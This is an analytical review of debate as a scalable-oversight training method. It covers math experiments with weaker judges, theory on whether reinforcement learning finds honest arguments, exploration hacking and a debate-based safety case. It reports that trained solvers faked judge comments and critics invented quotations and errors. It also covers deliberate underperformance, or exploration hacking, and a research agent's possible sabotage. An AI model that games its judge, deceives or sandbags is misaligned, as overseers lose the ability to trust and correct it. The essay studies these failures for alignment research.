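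Replying to the opponent did little to improve the judge's accuracy. The judge was 77% accurate on debates, and 75% accurate when it read one argument for each answer, written by models that never saw each other's speeches. Debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for a reply, worked as well as debates with two. The judge seems to have gained mainly from seeing evidence for both answers, whereas Irving and colleagues had counted on debaters exposing each other's lies.

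This experiment also could not show whether debate teaches a model to give true answers, because the researchers assigned the answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the same work, notes that the supervisor had become more accurate, but the aim is to train models that are more accurate themselves.

### Mathematics before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues pursued that aim in 2026 by letting the model choose its own answer. A solver writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic replies, and a judge decides whether the final answer is right. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both the solver and the critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with fixed weights. It can solve about 67% of the problems alone. The solver starts slightly below that level but soon passes it, so for most of training a weaker model supervises a stronger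 one.

| What determines the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy that training loses when a judge replaces the true answers. This gain is only two percentage points, and it is less certain than the statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this estimate treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also compare four debate runs with three runs without a critic and one run with true answers.

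The larger difference came after the peak, when accuracy fell without a critic but held steady with one. This matters because developers need the true answers to find the peak, and they won't have those for the questions that debate is meant for, so they would have to accept whatever model training ends with.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesses. It declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. But the critic wasn't the only difference between the runs. To keep training stable, they reduced the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Each step therefore pushed the solver much less toward finding the judge's weaknesses. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would help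 show how much of the difference in the judge's accuracy came from the critic.

### Tricks that work on every problem

Without a critic, the solver learned to add fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also took on an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same range of tricks.

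Such tricks work on every problem, which gives them an advantage over mathematics. A confident tone had the same advantage in the example of the lamp with 50 switches. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. When the true answers determined the reward, the model now did much better on practised problems than on new ones, but when the judge determined the reward, that gap grew only a little. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving problems correctly.

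Two attempted fixes that did not use a critic made the problem worse. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

### Looking for cycles

The win rate can stay stable even during the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared, since both sides may be changing at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the solver against critics from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later.

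Early in the run, later solvers did better than earlier ones against the same critic, and later critics did better against the same solver. The critic stopped making clear progress after about 25% of the run, and the solver after about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off. If the debaters had been cycling after that point, each new critic should have kept beating solvers from slightly before it. The tests showed no clear pattern of this kind, which is fairly good evidence that the debaters were not cycling by then.

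This result is weaker evidence that the solver and critic had reached an equilibrium. The solver from late in training never faced critics from the first part of training, so the test could not detect whether it had lost skills it learned earlier. No one trained a new opponent against the finished model, either. Researchers found the weaknesses of KataGo, a Go program, only by training a new opponent against it.

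### A critic that wins too easily

Debate worked in these runs only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge trusted long critiques too readily. Kenton and colleagues add in a separate post that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

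Even the restrained critic did not become honest. It learned to point out steps the solver had really skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The standard prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, yet training produced the same behaviour as under a prompt that asked for the strongest possible case against the solution.

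This happens because honesty is not the critic's best strategy when the solution is correct and the judge makes mistakes. The critic can expect almost no reward for saying that the solution is correct, but if it raises a misleading objection and turns one of the judge's eight votes, it earns an eighth of the full reward. Kenton and colleagues found that such quibbles occasionally won a fraction of the reward but rarely a majority of votes.

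A critic can gain more reward by bluffing than by getting better at explaining real errors. If three quarters of all solutions are correct, and a bluff turns one vote in ten against a correct solution, bluffing adds 0.075 to the critic's average reward. Learning to explain real errors so well that the judge rejects 80% of wrong solutions instead of 60% would be much harder and would add only 0.05. As the solver improves, fewer solutions contain errors, so bluffing accounts for even more of what the critic can gain.

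The order of play also favours the critic, which can tailor its critique to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit partly offsets this advantage, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the debaters declare a draw, but this did no better than training without a critic.

To find out whether the critic could have done better, they removed the incentive to bluff. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers in one of two ways:

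- The critic earned a reward for correctly stating whether the solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well.
- The critic earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict. Its reward rose only slowly.

Of these experiments, the second run comes closest to showing a learnability gap. Honest argument was the best strategy by design, and the first run showed that the model could learn to recognise the truth, but training did little to help it convey the truth to the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict. If it was too resistant, there may have been no persuasive honest argument to find, and the problem would be the judge rather than the training. They have not yet tested which explanation is right.

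### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could solve hardly any problems alone. Training went wrong fastest without a critic. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critic helped most. With rebuttals, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with a critic alone. Rebuttals had not helped when the judge was stronger.

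In the transcripts behind these better numbers, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added bold type and capital letters. Almost all of its valid objections concerned copying mistakes. The solver's rebuttals used the same emphatic style and accused the critic in turn. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, perhaps because the rebuttal contradicted the bluffs.

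Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would correct a solver instructed to deceive by giving a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower, and at first it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to answer wrongly. After roughly 20% of the run, it had learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy later peaked at about the usual level. The solver also recovered without a critic, so the recovery is not specific to debate. The critic again helped mainly by keeping the judge reliable afterwards.

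With the weak judge, they also told the critic to push for the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors, training did not correct this, and the judge kept believing them. Even so, the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without that instruction. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are mild. A model can drop an instruction in its prompt far more easily than a goal that earlier training has built into its weights.

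### Better answers from a judge that gets worse

A solver can improve even while the critic deceives the judge. Kenton and colleagues discuss a clearer case from concurrent work by Wells and others, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training, although the critic learned to denounce correct solutions so strongly that the judge rejected more and more of them.

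The research group Arcadia Alignment points out that the solver can improve even with an inaccurate judge, as long as the judge is informative on average. The table compares a lenient judge with one that the critic has made so cautious that it rejects almost everything, assuming that half of the solutions are correct and that training keeps only those the judge accepts.

| | Lenient judge | Frightened judge |
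|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct solutions | 90% | 10% |
| Accepts wrong solutions | 40% | 2% |
| Verdicts that match the truth | 75% | 54% |
| Odds of a correct answer after one round | 2.25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The overcautious judge does little better than a coin toss, but the solutions it accepts are more often correct. Training takes more compute because the judge accepts only 6% of solutions instead of 65%. Training stops working once the critic can get the judge to reject correct and incorrect solutions equally often, which may have happened in the runs without a word limit.

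Kenton and colleagues list several differences between their design and that of Wells and others. Wells and others started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already solve most of their problems, which were easier. They handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words, so some of the later gain in accuracy may reflect the model learning to be brief. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left their model room to improve as both solver and critic, and let it reason privately before it wrote.

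The length of the critiques seems more likely than any of this to explain why one judge held up and the other did not. The critic could speak last in both experiments, but Kenton and colleagues allowed it at most 150 words, and without that limit their critic took over as well.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

Debate training costs more than training a solver alone, so an untrained critic would be convenient if it were good enough. Arcadia Alignment studied this option without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored every combination. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost around $500.

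Choosing the highest-scoring of *n* solutions simulates training the solver, and choosing the most damaging of *m* critiques simulates training the critic. The 28 questions in the experiment were programming tasks, visual puzzles, and proofs in the formal language Lean.

- With no critic, stronger selection made the solver win more often but answer less accurately on the programming tasks. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by 20 points.
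- A critic removed the harmful effect on the programming tasks and helped on the Lean proofs.
- Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of taking an ordinary one, made almost no difference to accuracy.
- A rebuttal helped on the programming tasks and the puzzles but did harm on the Lean proofs.

A follow-up comment on the post adds that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, much more than picking the harshest one.

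This conflicts with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic with fixed weights did no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. The most likely reason for the conflict is that selection has a much weaker effect than training. Picking the best of 20 solutions can make any particular kind of solution at most 20 times as common. If the untrained model impersonates the judge once in 100,000 attempts, selection could raise that to once in 5,000, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to nearly every attempt. Over a long run, a solver can also learn what a fixed critic always overlooks. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that work across all questions, because it treats each question separately.

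The prompts may also matter, because Arcadia Alignment's critic had instructions never to concede and so started out behaving as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to in training. With so few questions, the method could also have missed a modest benefit. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming tasks, because they more often worked out a specific case in which the program failed.

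### When a judge gains from a critic

Debate can help only through its effect on the judge's decisions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming tasks and logic puzzles. The study involved no training, and the critic was free to agree with the solution.

Three judges classified solutions clearly better with a critic than after hearing only the solver's case. Their scores, which weight right and wrong solutions equally, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two judges gained nothing. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in at least 67%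 of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. It had begun to summarise the critique instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions for a critic to help as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

The successful judges may have been less independent than they looked. In a later update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*) found that the judge in their larger Qwen pair had a recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's verdict, even though it appeared to work through the problem itself almost every time.

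A judge like that is useful only as long as the critic's opinion carries information. In these experiments it did, since the critic had no reason to object to a solution it believed. A critic rewarded for winning soon objects to everything, and then the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected. The judge would have to assess the content of the objection, a skill these models often lacked. So a good result with an untrained critic doesn't predict a good result from training. The difference may also explain why Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, while Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge benefited from them, since rebuttals are more useful when there are bluffs to rebut.

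People may be better judges of debates than weak models are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single advocate did not help them. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

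A fixed model may therefore be a poor substitute for a human judge, and experiments that use one could make debate look worse than it is. But an accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than chance when there are two answers, so rewards from such judges would be very noisy. A trained debater could also have learned what misleads people from many thousands of verdicts.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

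All these experiments used simple forms of debate in which nobody splits a claim into subclaims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under the prover-estimator protocol, whose guarantee against obfuscated arguments depends on splitting claims this way. They used the same kind of reading-comprehension questions as Arnesen and colleagues. The prover and the estimator began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judges that the theory calls for. They checked the final subclaims several times, and the majority answer was used.

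The estimator trained in every round to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. The prover trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth round, following the theoretical recommendation to update the estimator more often. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion weights did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-weight model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave a probability close to 50% every time.

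Guan and Hou's prover barely changed during training, so its failure is little evidence of where the protocol's incentives would lead. The KL divergence between the prover and the original model, which measures how far training has shifted the prover's output probabilities, stayed almost perfectly flat. They remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the protocol's incentives do not match what gradient-based training can learn, and that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". It also contradicts the abstract's claim that the prover converged on a bad strategy.

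Simpler explanations could account for the lack of change. The prover received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, and a penalty kept it close to the original model. The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness, because checking an incoherent subclaim gives an almost random verdict. Guan and Hou list several of these problems as limitations, along with small models and shallow debates, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that scale was not the cause.

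If the estimator gives every subclaim a probability of about 50%, a prover that recognises one true subclaim can bet that 50% is too low and expect to win half a point. The prover didn't exploit this, either because it couldn't recognise a true subclaim or because it had too few updates to learn how.

In a structural failure, the same model, given the same number of updates, would instead learn the task when rewarded for true answers but fail to learn it when rewarded through the debate. Guan and Hou describe trained baselines in their methods, but their results compare the trained debaters only with frozen ones. They are right that an optimal strategy may not be learnable, but their experiment adds very little evidence either way about prover-estimator debate.

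### Honest answers without honest arguments

In the successful runs, training brought the answers closer to the truth, but the arguments, or at least the critic's, became less honest. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they keep only the solver's first turn when they deploy the model. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt, and think the protocol is working as intended even though the critic "may lie".

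One of Arcadia Alignment's transcripts shows how poorly a verdict and its justification can match. A program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a network, but it used a wrong formula. In a network with a centre connected to two tips, a walker who starts at the centre needs one step to reach a tip, and then on average two attempts of two steps each to reach the other. The correct answer is therefore five steps, but the formula gives six.

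One critique also arrived at six, concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another arrived at four, concluded that the formula was wrong, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but neither critique had the right number. A reward based on the verdict would reinforce the second critique, including its incorrect arithmetic.

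This may be harmless in competition mathematics, where the answer is a number and developers can discard the critique. But the solver's accuracy figures also count only final answers, and its late solutions still contained shortcuts, so even the part that developers keep may include unsound reasoning. In a research report or a safety assessment of a plan, the argument is most of what the user receives, and there is no separate answer to keep.

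Discarding the critic's words also does not remove what the network has learned. The solver and the critic share their weights, so the model that gives the more accurate answers has also learned to invent quotations and errors. Nobody has tested whether this behaviour carries over to other tasks. Separate weights would avoid the problem but double the memory training needs.

These results support the claim that a critic who often lies can still push a solver towards true answers, provided that the judge remains somewhat more likely to reject wrong solutions than right ones. They do not confirm the stronger theory behind debate, in which both sides play honestly at equilibrium. In mathematics, the judge can rely on its own calculations when the critic bluffs. For tasks without checkable answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a stronger model that takes no part in the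 training. That model could also score each claim the debaters make, which would show whether sound arguments become more or less common during training.

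## Evidence on whether reinforcement learning samples the honest strategy

In one of the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic learned to recognise wrong solutions but barely learned to convince the judge that they were wrong. Perhaps persuasive honest critiques existed but the model almost never wrote one. If so, training could hardly have reinforced them, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time.

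### One in a million against one in ten

Suppose a model, before training, writes a winning honest argument once in a million samples and a plausible false one once in ten. The honest argument wins 95% of its debates, the false one wins 60%, and everything else the model writes wins 30%. A run of 100,000 samples will contain about 10,000 copies of the false argument. The expected number of honest ones is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%.

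The average sample wins 33% of the time. The false argument wins more often than that, so training makes it more common. If developers split the run into ten rounds and train on the winning samples after each, the odds of the false argument double every round, and its share of samples rises from 10% to 99%. In nine runs out of ten, training would proceed exactly as if the honest argument did not exist.

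The reward favours honesty here. With infinitely many samples per round, the honest argument would gain on the false one by a factor of 1.58 each round and overtake it in round 26. With 100,000 samples per round, the honest argument usually isn't sampled, so its advantage doesn't affect the update. A run of three million samples would contain it at least once with 95% probability, and one early appearance might be enough for training to learn it. If training copied its winners closely, one honest argument among the first round's 3,300 winners would lead to about three in the next round, but ordinary updates change the model much less than that.

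This calculation treats each argument separately. A network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on related arguments could make the honest one more likely before it is first sampled.

### What the base model must cover

Theorists use the word coverage for how much probability the base model, the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts, gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient:

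*C* = max P<sub>best</sub>(*y* | *x*) / P<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*)

*C* is the largest value, over all questions *x* and responses *y*, of the probability that the best policy gives *y* to *x* divided by the base model's probability of doing so. If the best policy always gives an argument that the base model gives one time in a million, *C* is a million, which is roughly how many samples it takes to come across the argument by chance.

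They prove that no method can avoid this sampling requirement in general. Up to constant factors, a method must draw at least *C* samples, or e<sup>*R*/β</sup> if that is smaller, unless it can have a large share of all possible responses judged. Here *R* is the largest possible reward, and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward. To find it, the learner can either search through settings of the weights, which takes exponentially many attempts, or sample from the base model until the response appears. The theorem covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer.

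The penalty can also change which policy is best. Under it, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times e<sup>reward/β</sup>. In the example with β = 0.1, that policy uses the false argument 69% of the time and the honest one 0.02% of the time. Even if training converges perfectly, the honest argument becomes more common than the false one only when the penalty is weak enough that β is below about 0.03.

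Training can use fewer verdicts than samples. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses but asks for a reward only when a response differs enough from earlier ones. The number of samples still grows with *C*, while the number of verdicts doesn't. This is fairly good news for debate, since a million samples from a model cost far less than a million human verdicts. Foster and colleagues also prove that methods which explore only with the policies they are training cannot do the same in polynomial time. It is less clear whether deliberate exploration works in large language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compares it with random sampling and treats it as uncertain which older exploration techniques can scale to such models.

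Coverage falls quickly as arguments get longer. If a base model got each claim right half the time, it would write a fully correct 30-claim argument, like those in the physics debates, about once in a billion samples. Under stronger assumptions, and if the learner can restart from any partial response, Foster and colleagues can replace *C* with the same ratio for a single token (a word or part of a word). In this example, the ratio for a single claim is only 2.

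Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces coverage, which they measure by how often a response from the training text is at least *N* times rarer in the model's output. Choosing the best of roughly *N* samples works if this seldom happens and fails if it happens often. They prove that next-word prediction tends to give good coverage of whatever the training text contains, even when the model's total prediction error on long responses is large. But they assume that the text contains good responses reasonably often, and see little hope for next-word prediction otherwise.

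### A direct test of the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded four language models for producing a particular film quotation and gave no reward for near misses.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
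| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Model size does not explain this pattern. The largest model learned nothing, and the smallest reached 92.5% after extra practice on the quotation raised its starting rate to about 8%.

There is no universal threshold, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved one competition problem in about 4% of attempts, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate for the quotation. Rewarding only correct answers raised its success rate to just 10.2%. When the model also earned partial credit for five key parts of the solution, the rate reached 92.2%.

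The evidence from Clay and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that partial credit can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. The models that succeeded with partial credit started at about 0.5% and 4%. A version they had first trained not to give the right answer learned some of the steps but never solved the problem. Partial credit also requires someone who knows the key steps, and there may be no such person for the questions debate is meant for.

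### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever goes beyond what the base model can do. They mostly measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The training reward came from an automatic check of the answer. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them once the number of attempts, *k*, reached the tens or hundreds. The table follows one run of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics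 problems.

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues infer that training made the model produce existing solutions more often and lose some rare ones. A model trained instead to imitate a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts *k*.

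The losses are small compared with the gains, and with five other training algorithms pass@256 stayed within about two points of its starting value. But a model could lose a rare honest argument this way. A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) is consistent with these results. Within 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29 school-level problems that the model had been found to get right only after training.

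One objection is that a right answer may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed clearly ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a third benchmark, which includes many physics problems.

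A small language model graded the reasoning in that study. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 very hard school-level problems and five of six AIME problems. These results are compatible if base models can reason soundly about hard problems but do so less often than they give correct answers.

Wen and colleagues also prove that training makes sound reasoning more common whenever it is rewarded more often than unsound reasoning. That condition nearly always holds in mathematics, but in a debate it depends on the judge, and the critic that won extra votes by bluffing shows how it can fail. The theorem also requires that some of the samples contain sound reasoning.

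In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of training going beyond the base model. They invented a programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots, so no model could have seen solutions in it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems, so its true average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

Sun and colleagues first rewarded only programs that passed every test, but the model did not improve because no sample ever earned the reward. They then gave credit for each test passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, but this training gave the model a better starting point. When they switched back to the strict reward, the model solved fewer than 1% of problems for about 450 steps of 768 samples each, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

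Other work suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long models were trained and whether they had outside help. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the developers of ProRL, a method of prolonged training, similarly argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. The survey itself argues that training sharpens what the base model can already do and may add abilities close to the edge of its competence. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), guidance from a teacher on problems near that edge improved results across three families of models, whether they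 had one attempt or 256.

The dispute matters less for very rare arguments. An argument that comes up once in a million samples has a 0.03% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so pass@256 cannot distinguish it from one the model could never write. Both sides also agree that a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every sample fails.

### What pretraining changes about parity

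The parity proofs describe a learner that has no reason to prefer one set of bits to another. In the example of the lamp with 50 switches, such a learner picks the right ten about once in ten billion tries, so *C* is about ten billion. A pretrained model, by contrast, has seen a vast number of arguments in ordinary language and rarely writes an irrelevant one. If it raises the right objection once in 200 debates, training on verdicts will find that objection quickly. So parity is a poor guide wherever the honest argument combines familiar ideas, as it probably does in much of what people would want to debate.

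The analogy still holds when the answer depends on a fact specific to the question and nothing in the training text hints at that fact. Without tests or records of past debates, a pretrained model knows no more about this building's wiring than a random guesser. Pretraining also does not solve the problem of all-or-nothing rewards, which stopped a pretrained model on the chain-of-parities task.

Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits reinforcement learning. A model without pretraining would string words together at random and almost never earn a reward. But nearly all of a pretrained model's samples resemble what it would have written before reinforcement learning, and those that stray further are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. On questions that people cannot answer, the training text may contain many plausible mistakes and hardly any correct arguments, which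 could produce the odds of one in ten and one in a million.

### Exploration hacking

Besides missing the honest argument by chance, a model might avoid a rewarded behaviour on purpose so that training does not reinforce it, which is called exploration hacking. The Alignment Project's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a debater that could find the counterargument to a flawed claim but avoids doing so, and the debate reaches the wrong conclusion. Exploration hacking could happen even if every policy that earns the maximum reward is safe, because the model never reaches such a policy.

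A model may fail to give the right argument because it has not yet come across it or because it is holding it back. Both failures can look the same on a graph of the reward, which levels off below what is possible. More samples, easier questions or partial credit should help in the first case but may do little in the second. A model with its own aims could also withhold whichever arguments would most interfere with them, whereas chance failures would not follow that pattern.

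In the main controlled study, *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained language models to underperform on certain tasks. These models then resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while performing normally on related ones. The study also found that current frontier models, given enough information about their training, can reason explicitly about holding back. It shows that exploration hacking is possible, but the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models that resisted. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that a model's shortfall on some safety research grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

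### Proposed exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues want developers to have an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that a model is not passing up substantial reward. This evidence would cover both accidental and deliberate failures to explore, without requiring anyone to define or detect a hidden motive. They sketch six ways to get such a guarantee and say none is yet robust.

| Proposal | How far researchers have taken it |
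|---|---|
| Train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring | An idea; The Alignment Project invites research on it |
| Take the best of many samples from a trusted model as a minimum that the trained model should reach | An idea; The Alignment Project invites research on it |
| Freeze one debater, train the other further, and see whether the frozen one starts to lose | Researchers have done this with Go programs and found serious weaknesses; for debate it is an open problem |
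| Make small changes to the weights and look for signs of unexplored reward | An idea; the mathematics is not ready |
| Use the network's internal workings to explain why its reward stopped rising | An idea |
| Build models that explore badly on purpose and try countermeasures on them | Jang and colleagues have built such models and evaluated several countermeasures on them |

Sampling from a trusted model is the simplest method to try, but it can show that a better argument exists only if the trusted model finds one. With 1,000 samples per question, the trusted model would have a 63% chance of finding an argument that it produces once in a thousand samples on average, and a 0.1% chance of finding one that it produces once in a million. The method also becomes less informative as the trained model surpasses the trusted one.

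Training a new opponent is a more demanding test, because the opponent can adapt to the frozen debater's habits. But the opponent also learns by sampling, so if the decisive objection comes up once in a million attempts, a second run of 100,000 samples will probably miss it too. Starting the opponent from a different base model might help, since it would be less likely to miss the same objections or withhold them for the same reasons.

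For the weight-changing approach, Buhl and colleagues look to singular learning theory, which studies the shape of the error around a trained network's weights. Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, hopes the theory could show that apparent convergence is real, but says researchers are "pretty far from such results". One difficulty may be saddle points like the one Furman and colleagues found for parity, where small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement even though a perfect solution exists. Pfau also suggests searching for nearby inputs on which the model would behave worse or reveal a counterargument it had withheld. An efficient search seems to require tools that look inside the network.

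Jang and colleagues evaluated countermeasures including monitoring, adding noise to the weights and supervised fine-tuning. A method that works on their models might fail on a model that began holding back on its own, because nobody would know in advance which behaviour was missing.

All six proposals assume a judge that is mostly right. If the judge is easy to fool, a model that explores more thoroughly will find more ways to fool it, as the critic did in the preliminary debate runs that had no word limit.

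## What a learnability gap does to the safety argument

A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system will be safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system trained by debate, and they describe it as the first such sketch to use theory about training as its main evidence. Much of the other evidence is hypothetical because the research has not been done yet. The sketch shows where a real deployment decision would rely on proofs about honest play, and what would remain of the case if training never found that play.

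### Four claims about a research agent

The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human work. The main danger the sketch covers is sabotage, such as faked data or a hidden bug that makes a bad result look good.

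To call this safe, developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly larger limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

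The complexity proofs support claim 2, which assumes that training stops at a particular outcome. If training stops elsewhere, claim 2 can still be true, but it does not apply to the agent the developers have. Claims 3 and 4 are then unsupported too, because both need an error rate that only claims 1 and 2 can supply.

### The evidence that training gets there

Buhl and colleagues divide claim 1 into three parts. An efficient pair of models that plays the equilibrium must exist, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium must be close to a global one.

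They would offer a proof that an efficient honest strategy exists. "Efficient" here means that the estimator may need more computation than the prover, but only by a polynomial factor. Existence is the best-supported part of claim 1, although the factor in the published proof is enormous.

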